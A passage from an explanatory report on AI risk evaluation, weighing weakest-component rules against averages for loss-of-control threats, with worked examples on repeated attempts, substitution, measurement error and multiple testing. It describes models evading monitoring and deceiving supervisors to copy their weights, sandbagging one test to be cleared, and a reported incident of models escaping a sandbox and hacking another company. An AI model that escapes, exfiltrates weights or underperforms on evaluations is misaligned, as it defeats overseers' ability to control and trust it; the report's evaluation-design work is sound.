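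To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers secretly altered 3 of the 12 baseline estimates, and the reasons given for them, before sending all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about the review process, but it tested only one person and doesn't show that the other nine estimates were accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether the method can work for loss of control. Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend it to, but acknowledge that these scenarios have no AI-free baseline to start from. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue that it fails at every stage. Unlike cyberattacks, which have a standard list of tactics and decades of records, loss of control has no established division into steps and no catastrophic precedents. They also consider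 tests of propensity too immature to supply reliable inputs.

Their objection is strong against a precise estimate of the overall chance but weaker against an upper limit, which requires good evidence about only one step. If evaluators could show that a model has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing one necessary step, its overall chance would be below 1 per cent whatever happened at the others. This is the best practical argument for concentrating on the weakest component, and the reasoning behind safety cases based on inability. The argument depends on that step being necessary and on the estimate being right.

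### What happens when a model can try again

The upper limit applies to a single attempt. If Model A has a 0.162 chance each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.162)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

With two attempts, Model A's chance of success rises to 0.30, above the limit of 0.2 that its weakest step sets for a single attempt. After ten attempts, Model B's chance is 0.91, and the gap between the two models is small, even though their minimum scores are 0.2 and 0.6.

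For this reason, Murray, Barrett and colleagues count attempts separately in their models of misuse, with one figure for the number of attackers and another for the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI can increase either without making any single attempt more likely to work. A sequence that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still produce about one success a year if attackers tried it a thousand times a year.

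The ten-attempt calculation is wrong if the model fails the same tasks every time. A score of 0.2 could mean that a model succeeds at any given task one time in five, or that it always succeeds at a fifth of the tasks and never at the rest. In the second case, repeating an attempt in the same situation helps only with the other steps. Ten attempts would raise Model A's chance of success from 0.162 to about 0.2, and the weakest component would keep further attempts from raising it above 0.2. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by running each task many times and checking whether the successes are spread across the tasks or concentrated in a few.

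The calculation is also wrong if a failed attempt can prevent later ones. If supervisors shut the model down after any failure, Model A gets only one attempt and its chance of success stays at 0.162. If half of its failures lead to a shutdown, its chance of success over up to ten attempts is about 0.28.

Whether people notice a failure can matter more than how often failures happen. Suppose that a model is always shut down if it fails to spot the monitoring or deceive the supervisors, but that nobody notices when it fails at the technical work. Model A mostly fails at the technical work, so it usually gets to try again, and its chance of success over ten attempts is about 0.45. Model B often fails in ways that expose it, and its chance is about 0.25. Model A is now more dangerous despite having the weaker component, even though all three steps are still necessary and independent.

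Whether to judge by the weakest component depends on how many attempts are possible and what ends them, so a threat model has to specify both.

### Do experts agree on what is necessary?

At a high level, the premise that every component is necessary is hard to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues describes three requirements for a severe loss of control: an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. If any one is missing, the scenario fails almost by definition. Huang and colleagues, who drew on theories of criminal behaviour, divide the risk in a similar way.

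But no test measures "sufficient capabilities" directly, so evaluators have to name particular abilities to test. Bengio and colleagues list seven: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. They call the list non-exhaustive and report that experts do not agree on what combination or level would be required. They do expect a system to need several capabilities in sequence, over a long period and in real-world conditions, which supports a conjunctive threat model in general but does not identify its components.

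The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reports disagreement about which capabilities are necessary, what smaller abilities each consists of, and at what level they become dangerous. Even for threats that involve autonomous replication and adaptation, researchers dispute whether a system would strictly need to replicate itself. The thresholds companies had published by then did not settle the matter. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research, for example, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and it did not specify how much research ability a loss of control would require.

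Stix and colleagues also found no accepted way to account for capabilities that become dangerous in combination. Companies typically set a threshold for each capability separately, so they have no rule for a model that is moderately strong in several.

Part of the disagreement is about what loss of control means. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes ideas ranging from a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory to people gradually becoming dependent on AI. The abilities needed for the first may be irrelevant to the second. Carlucci and colleagues examined a hypothetical AI company, reconstructed from public documents, in which an AI agent writes code. They found that reviewers who check each change separately cannot notice a slow drift in the company's security policies. Control could weaken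 this way without the agent deceiving anyone, so a low deception score would not rule it out.

The most direct attempt to gather evidence on supposedly necessary properties comes from Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed threat models and took from them eight properties:

- agency;
- autonomous replication;
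- goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not later use);
- persuasion;
- reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system earns its reward);
- self-preservation;
- situational awareness;
- strategic deception.

They then assessed 19 studies of these properties but declined to combine the results into an estimate for loss of control. They point out that the threat models do not show that the eight properties together would be sufficient for it, and that nobody has validated a model of how the properties combine.

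They are right to be cautious, and it is also doubtful that every property is necessary. They describe persuasion as generally useful, which is a weaker claim than saying a system could not escape control without it. Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking are different ways for a system to end up doing something its developers did not want, and it is not obvious why a threat would require both. A rule that treated systems as dangerous only if they had all eight properties would probably miss some dangerous ones.

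The review also tests the premise that evaluators can measure the components. For each study, three of the researchers judged whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the results would carry over to real use. A study that was insufficient in any one respect counted as "speculative". This conjunctive rule is justified because a realistic setting cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing. Its drawback, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, is that a positive finding from a somewhat artificial test gets the same label as no evidence at all.

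None of the studies did well on whether their results carry over to real use. Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", autonomous replication "speculative", and situational awareness "weakly implausible". These labels grade the evidence, not the level of the ability. If someone still took the lowest label as the verdict on loss of control, situational awareness would decide it, and that is the property whose label depends most on the raters. With stricter raters it becomes "highly implausible", and with more generous ones "weakly plausible".

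Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, which seems to contradict this result, but the two reviews are partly about different things. Uuk and colleagues covered models released up to mid-2025 and looked for genuine self-knowledge, and they worried that a model might recognise a public test because it had seen the questions in training. The weight-copying threat depends on whether the model can tell when someone is monitoring it. A model might do that well while knowing very little about itself, so an evaluator who relied on a test of self-knowledge could identify as weakest a component that the threat doesn't depend on.

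Some necessary components are easier to establish because they belong to the deployment rather than the model. Stix and colleagues recommend concentrating on these: where people use an AI system, what tools and connections it has, and what it has permission to do. For example, a model cannot send its weights out without a connection that allows it, and an engineer can check for one without estimating the model's abilities. In this case all three premises can hold, at least for a time. But Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might persuade people to give them wider access, or find ways around the restrictions themselves, in which case the barrier would depend on the model's abilities.

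## When can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

A weak component is a barrier only if nothing else can do its job. An average allows any strength to make up for any weakness at a set rate of exchange. In practice a weakness stops mattering only in particular circumstances:

- another ability performs the same function;
- the model uses a strong ability to acquire the one it lacks;
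- a person, a tool or another AI system supplies what is missing;
- a permissive setting lowers the level that the harm requires.

Each of these calls for a different correction to the weakest-component rule, and none of them amounts to taking an average.

### Another ability performs the same function

A model can often complete a step in more than one way. If it cannot read a computer screen, for instance, it may be able to do the same job by typing commands.

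Model A scores 0.9 on situational awareness, 0.9 on deception and 0.2 on autonomous action. Suppose that running ready-made software would do the technical work just as well, and that A scores 0.7 at that. It now has two routes to copying the weights:

- working step by step: min(0.9, 0.9, 0.2) = 0.2
- using ready-made software: min(0.9, 0.9, 0.7) = 0.7

A needs only one route to work, so its result rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The general rule is to take the best route, judged by its weakest step:

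result = maximum over all routes of (minimum over the steps of that route)

With separate cut-offs, evaluators flag a model if it reaches every cut-off on at least one route. The cut-offs can differ between routes. For example, ready-made software might be easier to use but also easier for supervisors to notice, in which case that route would require better deception. Evaluators therefore can't pick the best score at each step without checking that the steps belong to the same route.

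The mean of A's four scores is 0.675, close to the best route's 0.7, but the two rules respond differently when the scores change. If A scored only 0.1 with ready-made software, its best route would still score 0.2, because an option that A cannot use does not make it less capable. The mean would fall to 0.525, below the 0.667 that A had before anyone tested the fourth ability. Raising situational awareness from 0.9 to 1 would increase the mean but leave the best route at 0.7. Only an ability that performs the same function can replace autonomous action, so great skill at chemistry or poetry would not help.

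The best route's score can still understate the danger if the model can try more than one route. If A's scores of 0.2 and 0.7 were chances of success, and the two routes failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.76, compared with 0.7 for the best route alone.

A bigger problem is that evaluators can score only the routes they have thought of. Adding a route can raise the result but never lower it, so an incomplete list tends to produce false clearances. The argument that one very weak step caps the overall chance of success holds only if every route includes that step.

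### Long context and retrieval in place of memory

The best-documented substitution in current AI systems is the use of the context window, the text that a model can take in at once, in place of long-term memory. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet people use such models for work that involves a lot of new information. They put the information, which may be an entire codebase, into the context window.

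Within a single session, a long context can provide much of what durable memory would, since the model can refer back to earlier work and track its progress. The model does not learn from the experience, so the next session starts from nothing unless someone loads the material again. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

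Retrieval also helps a model that recalls facts unreliably, by searching outside documents and adding what it finds to the context. Developers can adapt it to search private records. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that looking up facts in a database does not replace a memory that changes with experience, which a system needs for real learning and for understanding a situation that develops over time.

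"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. Its tests try to look past these workarounds because the aim is to find out whether a system has the abilities that people have. A risk evaluator needs to know only whether the system can complete the dangerous step, and so should count a workaround wherever it works. For example, if copying the weights takes four hours, a long context may hold everything the model needs, but a scheme that lasts several weeks is more likely to exceed that context.

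Giving credit for a workaround can greatly raise a strict index. If GPT-5's working memory score of 4 out of 10 replaced its zero on storage, the geometric mean that Fourati calculates from the published scores would rise from 15 to 56 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because short tests of working memory don't show how well a long context preserves information through a real project. But a zero is too low for any task that fits within one session. Evaluators therefore have to test the substitute on tasks as long as the threat requires.

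### Acquiring the missing component

A model may also use an ability it has to obtain one it lacks. The harm still requires the missing ability, but the model's score on it would be higher by the time of the harm than it was when tested.

Suppose that Model A could build a tool that would raise its autonomous action score from 0.2 to 0.8, and that it scores 0.5 at building such tools. Building the tool adds a step, so the new route scores min(0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8) = 0.5, which just meets a cut-off of 0.5 on every component. But the route fails if building the tool requires long, unaided work, because A would then need the ability the tool is meant to supply. The extra step also gives supervisors another chance to notice what A is doing.

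A model's hacking ability may make up for a lack of access. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Someone who judged those models by the connections they were given would have missed the access they could gain by hacking.

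Stix and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a "state of vulnerability", which society enters when AI systems either have enough resources, access, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control or could obtain them independently. On this view, an evaluator should score both what a model has on the day of the test and what it could plausibly get.

### Help from outside

When a person and a model work together, each can cover the components on which the other is weak. If they can hand work over without loss, evaluators should take the higher of their two scores on each component, then use the lowest of those as the combined score. Suppose a technician scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8 on the three components. Alone, neither the technician nor Model A scores above 0.2 overall. Together they score min(0.9, 0.9, 0.8) = 0.8.

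CSIS describes this using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, equipment and access that the actor can use to reach it. A state or a trained expert already has many of the rungs, and AI may add some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore be far more dangerous in one actor's hands than in another's.

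The ladder picture is useful, but simply counting rungs could mislead readers because some rungs have no replacement. CSIS gives the examples of propaganda without an audience that trusts it and an explanation of uranium enrichment without centrifuges. More text from the model would not supply the trust or the centrifuges.

CSIS reports a biology study in which non-experts who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, also reported by CSIS, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. A likely explanation is that the models supplied knowledge, but this did not make up for a lack of practical skill. However, the trial used models from mid-2025 and may have missed a real effect.

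Other AI systems can also help make up for a model's weakness. According to one timeline CSIS cites, OpenAI's models used shared infrastructure to coordinate with one another weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Testing one model alone would not measure what such a group could do.

### A permissive setting

Sometimes a deployment's tools and permissions make the harm easier, even though neither the model nor a helper has improved.

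Suppose Model A's employer has already given it an account on an outside server and a program for transferring large files. Copying the weights might then need a score of only 0.15 on autonomous action instead of 0.5. A's score is still 0.2, but that is now 0.05 above the cut-off instead of 0.3 below it. An evaluator who looked only at the minimum score would see no change. If nobody monitored the agent, the threat might not require situational awareness either.

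Limiting a model's access can reduce its risk. Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions it needs for its task. An evaluator can therefore judge the same model safe in a restricted deployment and unsafe in a permissive one, but has to revisit the verdict whenever someone widens the model's access.

### Abilities that are useful only together

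The opposite of substitution is complementarity, where one ability is of little use without another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory at once.

Uuk and colleagues warn that tests of loss-of-control properties miss how abilities depend on one another because they examine each property largely in isolation. They suggest that situational awareness may be a prerequisite for autonomous replication and for sandbagging. A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately underperform on it. They also point out that dangerous properties may depend on ordinary abilities that the tests leave out, such as running code or searching the web.

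Suppose a model underperforms convincingly in 90 per cent of trials when evaluators tell it that it is being tested, but recognises a test unaided only 10 per cent of the time. It could then sandbag without being told in at most 10 per cent of tests, so the score of 0.9 taken alone overstates the present danger. But a small improvement in recognising tests could let the model use a skill it already has, so the danger could increase much faster than either score. An average would show neither effect. Huang and colleagues face the same difficulty when they average related properties within a factor.

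The suggestion about situational awareness is still a hypothesis. In their ratings, Uuk and colleagues lean against situational awareness but in favour of strategic deception, though they describe the two as closely linked. The models may have had more awareness than the tests detected, or they may be able to deceive with less of it than the theory implies. Researchers would need an experiment that varies one property and observes the other to choose between these explanations.

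### Measuring substitution

Such an experiment needs a complete task that stands in for the threat and is safe to run in isolation. The researchers run it with and without one component, keeping the model, tools, time limit and all other components the same. They might supply situational awareness by telling the model who is watching, or remove memory by deleting its notes between sessions. They then repeat the comparison with the other components set to several different levels and record how often the model completes the whole task.

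The table shows three invented sets of results for two components, X and Y, with success rates in per cent.

| Relationship | Neither | X only | Y only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Independent contributions | 10 | 35 | 35 | 60 |
| Complements | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Adding ability X helps less when ability Y is already present if the two are substitutes, and more if they are complements. Researchers need to avoid tasks on which success is already near 100 per cent, because any addition will seem to help less on those tasks, however the two abilities are related.

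Several recent studies have run experiments of this kind on ordinary tasks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided an AI agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They began with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in every module and then substituted a stronger one in all 16 possible combinations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, the results on 250 algebra problems included the following:

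| Modules using the stronger model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Planning | 18.4% |
| Planning and action | 63.2% |
| Planning, reasoning and action | 78.0% |

Better planning alone did not help. The paper describes 18.4 per cent as an improvement, but it is eight problems fewer than the starting point. Better action made a large difference, but these four results cannot show whether it needed good planning, because they do not include better action alone. The modules also do not isolate abilities cleanly, since a stronger model in the action module also adds its own reasoning.

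Yang and colleagues summarise each module's contribution by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding a component to each combination it could join. This helps in deciding which module to upgrade, but it doesn't show whether one module can substitute for another. In all three rows of the invented example, X and Y each have a Shapley value of 25 percentage points, so the separate results for each combination are needed to tell whether the components can replace each other or depend on each other.

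Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested an agent with all 32 combinations of five components: planning instructions, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The agent answered questions that required combining several facts, and Liu scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, every combination that included tools scored at least 0.142, and no combination without them scored above 0.099. The other four components never made up for the loss of tools in this test, but removing the tools also removed the instructions for submitting an answer, which may also have lowered the scores.

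Liu also found that some components helped or hurt depending on what else was present. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it from 0.160 to 0.254. This reversal may be largely due to chance. The first change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the combination of these four components averaged only 0.170 over ten repetitions. Adding up the components' separate contributions explained 92 per cent of the variation between the 32 combinations, and allowing for interactions between pairs made predictions worse.

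The effect of reflection changed with the strength of the underlying model. Over ten repetitions with the smaller model, adding reflection to tools lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193. With a 70-billion-parameter model it raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though Liu ran that comparison only once. If the result holds, the results of an experiment on a weak model could be wrong for a stronger one.

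*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) provides the clearest test of one component replacing another, comparing three ways of planning within the same agent. On ToolSandbox, a set of tool-using tasks, a planner that works backwards through the dependencies between actions scored 78.1, against 64.4 when a language model wrote the plan. A full search scored another 8.9 points higher. The dependency planner ignores the possibility that one action will undo a condition that another needs. On tasks where that could not happen, the dependency planner provided most of the benefit and the full search had no clear advantage. Whether two components are interchangeable can therefore depend on the task, so evaluators have to test a proposed substitute under the conditions of the threat.

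Experiments that remove a component can also make it look more necessary than it is. *SkillShapley* (2026), which measures how much each step of a written procedure contributes to an agent's success, warns that removing an intermediate step may make the whole procedure fail. The agent fails because later steps depend on the missing one, even though a different procedure might work without it. To test whether a model needs an ability, researchers should therefore remove the ability and then give the model time and freedom to find another way to do the task.

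## How do measurement errors affect each rule?

The comparisons so far have mostly treated a model's scores as exact. In practice, a score differs from the model's true level because evaluators can run only a limited number of tasks and because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Averaging cancels out many of these errors, but under a conjunctive rule a single score that is off by chance can determine the result.

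### Why the lowest reading tends to be too low

Suppose a threat requires five abilities and a model's true score on each is 0.60. Suppose also that each test has a standard error of 0.05, so about two thirds of readings fall within 0.05 of the true score. A test of about 100 pass-or-fail tasks is roughly that precise.

If the errors are independent, high and low readings partly cancel in the mean. The mean's standard error is then 0.05 / √5, or about 0.022, and its readings centre on the correct value of 0.60.

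The minimum picks out whichever of the five readings came out worst. For errors that follow a bell curve, the lowest of five readings lies on average 1.16 standard errors below the centre:

0.60 − 1.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.54

With ten required abilities instead of five, the expected lowest reading is 0.52. A longer list therefore makes the model look safer, even though its true score is 0.60 on every ability. Running four times as many tasks per test halves the bias, so the lowest of five readings averages about 0.57.

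The size of the bias depends on how a model's scores are spread. Model A's true score of 0.2 on autonomous action is so far below its other two scores that autonomous action nearly always has the lowest reading, so the bias disappears. Model B's true scores are all 0.6, but its lowest reading averages about 0.56. Taking the minimum therefore most understates the scores of evenly capable models, which are the ones the rule is supposed to identify.

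One remedy is to test the lowest-scoring component again and use only the new reading. The new reading doesn't tend to be too low, because the evaluators chose the component before taking it. If that component isn't truly the weakest, the result will tend to be too high, which is the safer direction.

### How missed detections multiply

A verdict based on separate cut-offs has the same problem. If a model has all five abilities at dangerous levels, and each test detects its ability with probability 0.9, the chance that all five tests do so is

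0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The other 41 per cent of such models are wrongly cleared. To catch 90 per cent of all such models, each test would need to detect the ability it measures about 98 per cent of the time.

A test detects an ability more often the further the true score is above the cut-off. The next table uses a standard error of 0.05, independent errors, and a cut-off of 0.55 for each component and for the mean. It assumes that the harm requires a true score of at least 0.55 on all five abilities.

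| True scores | Meets the conditions for harm? | Flagged by separate cut-offs | Flagged by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 0.60 | yes | 42% | 99% |
| Four of 0.60, one of 0.45 | no | 1% | 81% |

Separate cut-offs (the conjunctive rule) miss most models of the first kind and almost never raise a false alarm about the second, while the mean does the reverse. The mean's false alarms have little to do with measurement error, because the second kind of model has a true mean of 0.57 and perfect tests would flag it every time. The conjunctive rule's false clearances come entirely from measurement error, so better tests would remove them.

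The rule with separate cut-offs performs worst when a model's true scores are exactly at all five cut-offs. Each reading is then as likely to fall below its cut-off as above it, and the rule flags the model about 3 per cent of the time.

### When tests share the same error

Several tests can go wrong for the same reason. A model may score too low on all of them if evaluators give it poor tools or if it refuses tasks that look harmful. The table shows how results for the model with five true scores of 0.60 change as the errors become more correlated. The last column assumes that each test on its own has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the ability it measures.

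| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the mean | Expected lowest reading | Chance of detecting all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.54 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 90% |

When the errors are identical, no reading is unluckier than the others, so the bias of the minimum disappears. The mean loses its advantage too, because there is nothing left to cancel, and it is no more precise than a single test. (These are correlations between errors. Whether the abilities themselves go together is a separate matter.)

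The conjunctive rule would do worse if the tests never failed together than if they failed independently. Their separate 10 per cent chances of failure would add up, and the rule would miss half of the dangerous models.

Running more tasks makes each score more precise but does not correct errors that have a shared cause. If poor tools have lowered all five scores by 0.1, both the mean and the minimum will still be about 0.1 too low.

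### Evidence from examinations

Examiners have studied these errors for decades because many courses and professions require a pass in every part. Healthcare educators often feel strongly about this requirement, according to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (2025), even though a combined mark tends to be more reliable.

As with hiring rules, the findings apply to AI testing with the labels reversed. A chance measurement error that would fail a qualified candidate instead clears a dangerous model.

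Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, examined 147 medical students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written papers and a practical examination. Nobody can directly observe who is truly qualified, so they estimated the distribution of true ability from the spread of marks and the reliability of each examination. They then calculated how often measurement error would put a student on the wrong side of a pass mark. Douglas (2007) had developed this approach in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*. In her simulations, adding up the scores worked consistently well under almost all conditions.

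Seven of the 147 students failed at least one part, close to the 7.8 that the Heidelberg calculation predicted. The calculation estimated that 2.3 per cent of students were unqualified in at least one subject. Under the rule, 82 per cent of them would fail, along with about 3.5 per cent of the qualified students. Because there were far more qualified students, only 36 per cent of those who failed would be unqualified.

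If this were a test for dangerous abilities, 64 per cent of its clearances would be wrong. That figure depends on how common dangerous models are, and here they correspond to the qualified students, who made up almost all of the Heidelberg group. If half the models were dangerous and the two error rates stayed the same, about 4 per cent of clearances would be wrong.

Heidelberg also lets students retake each part twice. Assuming that students' knowledge doesn't change between attempts, Möltner and colleagues calculated that retakes would cut the share of qualified students who ultimately fail from 3.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but raise the share of unqualified students who pass from 17 per cent to more than half. An evaluator who ran each precursor test three times and kept the best result should likewise expect far fewer false clearances and many more false alarms.

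Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, compared the two rules by simulating groups of 2,000 students taking 8 or 12 courses. She based the simulations on the marks of psychology students in Rotterdam and varied the reliability of the tests, the correlation between courses and the number of retakes. The results below are averages over all these conditions, with marks from 1 to 10.

| Pass mark | Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
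|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Pass every course | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| 5.5 | Pass on average | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| 6.0 | Pass every course | 37% | 14% | 17% |
| 6.0 | Pass on average | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| 6.5 | Pass every course | 42% | 7% | 10% |
| 6.5 | Pass on average | 5% | 44% | 23% |

For AI models, the third column corresponds to false clearance and the fourth to false alarm. The last column can mislead because a rule can make few errors overall and still have a high error rate in the third column. With a pass mark of 6.5, requiring a pass in every course gives fewer wrong decisions overall than the average does, yet it fails 42 per cent of the qualified students, because very few students truly reach 6.5 in every course. Similarly, if few AI models are truly dangerous, a conjunctive rule could have excellent overall accuracy while clearing a large share of the dangerous ones.

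Yocarini judged each rule against its own standard, so "qualified" means a high enough true average under one rule and a high enough true mark in every course under the other. The comparison therefore measures how closely decisions based on noisy marks match those based on true marks under each rule, not which rule is right. The exact percentages also depend on including some quite unreliable tests, and the gap between the rules was smaller when tests were more reliable.

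Observed results from a small surgical study show a similar pattern. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* (2024), 13 trainees each performed eight simulated operations. Nine reached the overall pass mark, including all the senior trainees, but only one passed all eight stations. Measurement error may explain some of this gap, but two stations were also very hard, with four trainees passing each. Adding a hard component to a conjunctive rule has much the same effect as adding a noisy one.

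Yocarini also mentions an older result from test theory that when scores contain error, separate cut-offs are not the best rule for the observed scores, even if they are exactly right for the true scores.

Suppose each cut-off is 0.5, each standard error is 0.05, the errors are independent, and evaluators had no prior reason to expect one level of ability over another. One model scores 0.49 on the first ability and 0.9 on the other four. Only the first ability is in doubt, so the chance that all five true scores reach the cut-off is about 42 per cent. A second model scores 0.51 on all five. Each of its true scores has a 58 per cent chance of reaching the cut-off, so the chance that all five do is less than 7 per cent. Separate cut-offs clear the first model and flag the second, even though the first is more likely to have all five true scores at or above the cut-off.

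A better rule would estimate the chance that every true score reaches its cut-off, and flag the model when that chance exceeds a set level. That level would depend on how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed detection. Under this rule, high readings could make up for doubt about a borderline score, but not for a score that is clearly too low. If the first model's borderline reading had been 0.2 instead of 0.49, the chance would be practically zero, however high its other scores were.

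### What it takes to prove a shortfall

Until now, a reading slightly below the cut-off has been enough to clear a model. A more careful evaluator would clear it only if the reading were lower than measurement error could plausibly explain. The usual standard is a test at the 5 per cent level, where the evaluator concludes that an ability is below its cut-off only if a model exactly at the cut-off would produce a reading that low at most 5 per cent of the time. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.05, the reading has to be below about 0.42.

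That controls the error for one ability, but a conjunctive rule clears the model if any of the five falls short, which gives five opportunities for a mistake. If all five true scores lie exactly at their cut-offs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226

An evaluator who believed the error rate was 5 per cent would therefore wrongly clear such a model up to 22.6 per cent of the time, or up to 40 per cent with ten abilities. The same problem arises in drug trials that measure several outcomes. The FDA, the American drug regulator, warns in its guidance on such trials that analysing more outcomes makes a false conclusion about at least one of them more likely, unless the analysis corrects for how many there are.

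The simplest correction is to test each ability at the 1 per cent significance level. The chance of wrongly finding a shortfall in at least one of the five abilities is then at most 5 per cent, however the errors are related. This makes real shortfalls harder to prove. In the example, a reading would have to be below about 0.38 instead of 0.42. To keep an 80 per cent chance of proving a given shortfall, the evaluators would need about 60 per cent more tasks in each test.

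They can avoid that drawback by choosing the limiting component beforehand, based on the threat model or an earlier round of tests, and testing only that one at the 5 per cent level. This works only if they choose before seeing the five results. If they name the lowest one afterwards, they are again selecting the reading most likely to be low because of measurement error.

The opposite conclusion, that all five abilities exceed their cut-offs, needs no correction. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for buyers who check a product against several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds and limits on shrinkage. The buyer tests each property at 5 per cent and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

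If the fabric is unacceptable, at least one property fails its standard. The test of that property passes it by mistake at most 5 per cent of the time, and the other tests can only make acceptance less likely. The overall risk of accepting unacceptable fabric is therefore at most 5 per cent, and it is greatest when one property lies right at its limit and the rest are far above theirs. If five properties all lay at their limits and the errors were independent, the chance of accepting the fabric would be about 3 in 10 million. Berger also showed that, under fairly restrictive conditions, no other reasonable test with the same limit on the buyer's risk rejects good fabric less often.

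This procedure protects a fabric buyer from a bad product, but when it is applied to dangerous abilities, it protects the developer from a false alarm. If it does not find a model dangerous, that is no evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model's true scores on five abilities are all 0.60 and each cut-off is 0.5. Evaluators need a reading above about 0.58 to conclude that an ability exceeds its cut-off, and all five readings would be that high only about 11 per cent of the time. An evaluator who treated "not proven dangerous" as "safe" would clear this model the other 89 per cent of the time.

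Many results will be inconclusive. If a model scores 0.56 on all five abilities, for example, no score is high enough to show that the ability exceeds its cut-off or low enough to show that it falls short.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

These calculations cover random error, which more testing can reduce. Poor elicitation is harder to correct because it usually biases scores downwards. A thousand tasks run with the wrong tools will give a precise estimate that is too low.

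Suppose a model's five true scores are all 0.60, but weak elicitation lowers one measured score to 0.30. The minimum drops to 0.30, and a conjunctive rule with cut-offs of 0.5 classifies the model as safe instead of dangerous. The mean falls by only a fifth of the error, from 0.60 to 0.54.

Deliberate underperformance has the same effect, and a conjunctive rule makes it easy because a model needs to fail only one test to be cleared. Lowering a single score from 0.60 to 0.49 would be enough. To bring its mean below 0.5 by lowering only that score, the model would have to reduce it to less than 0.10, which evaluators would be more likely to notice. But the model could also bring its mean below 0.5 by underperforming slightly on all five tests, without any single score looking odd.

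The conjunctive rule is more robust when a score is too high. If a model saw one test's questions during training, its inflated score on that test cannot get it flagged as long as another required ability truly falls short.

AI companies already use this kind of conjunctive reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on its member developers' practices, calls it a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify the abilities whose absence would stop an attacker from causing severe harm, and developers can treat the risk as low if the model lacks one or more of them. A model may also score low for other reasons, such as refusal or deliberate underperformance, so the report recommends testing a version with fewer safety restrictions, varying the prompts, comparing different kinds of test, and leaving a margin for better techniques. It also warns that a model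 that fails with today's tools may pass with later ones, so a clearance may need an expiry date.

Recent evidence suggests that weak elicitation can make measured capability much lower. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models with different limits on the number of tokens, or fragments of words, they could process and produce per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the difficulty of the cyber tasks the best models could handle rose steeply with the limit. With 2.5 million tokens per task, these models had an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

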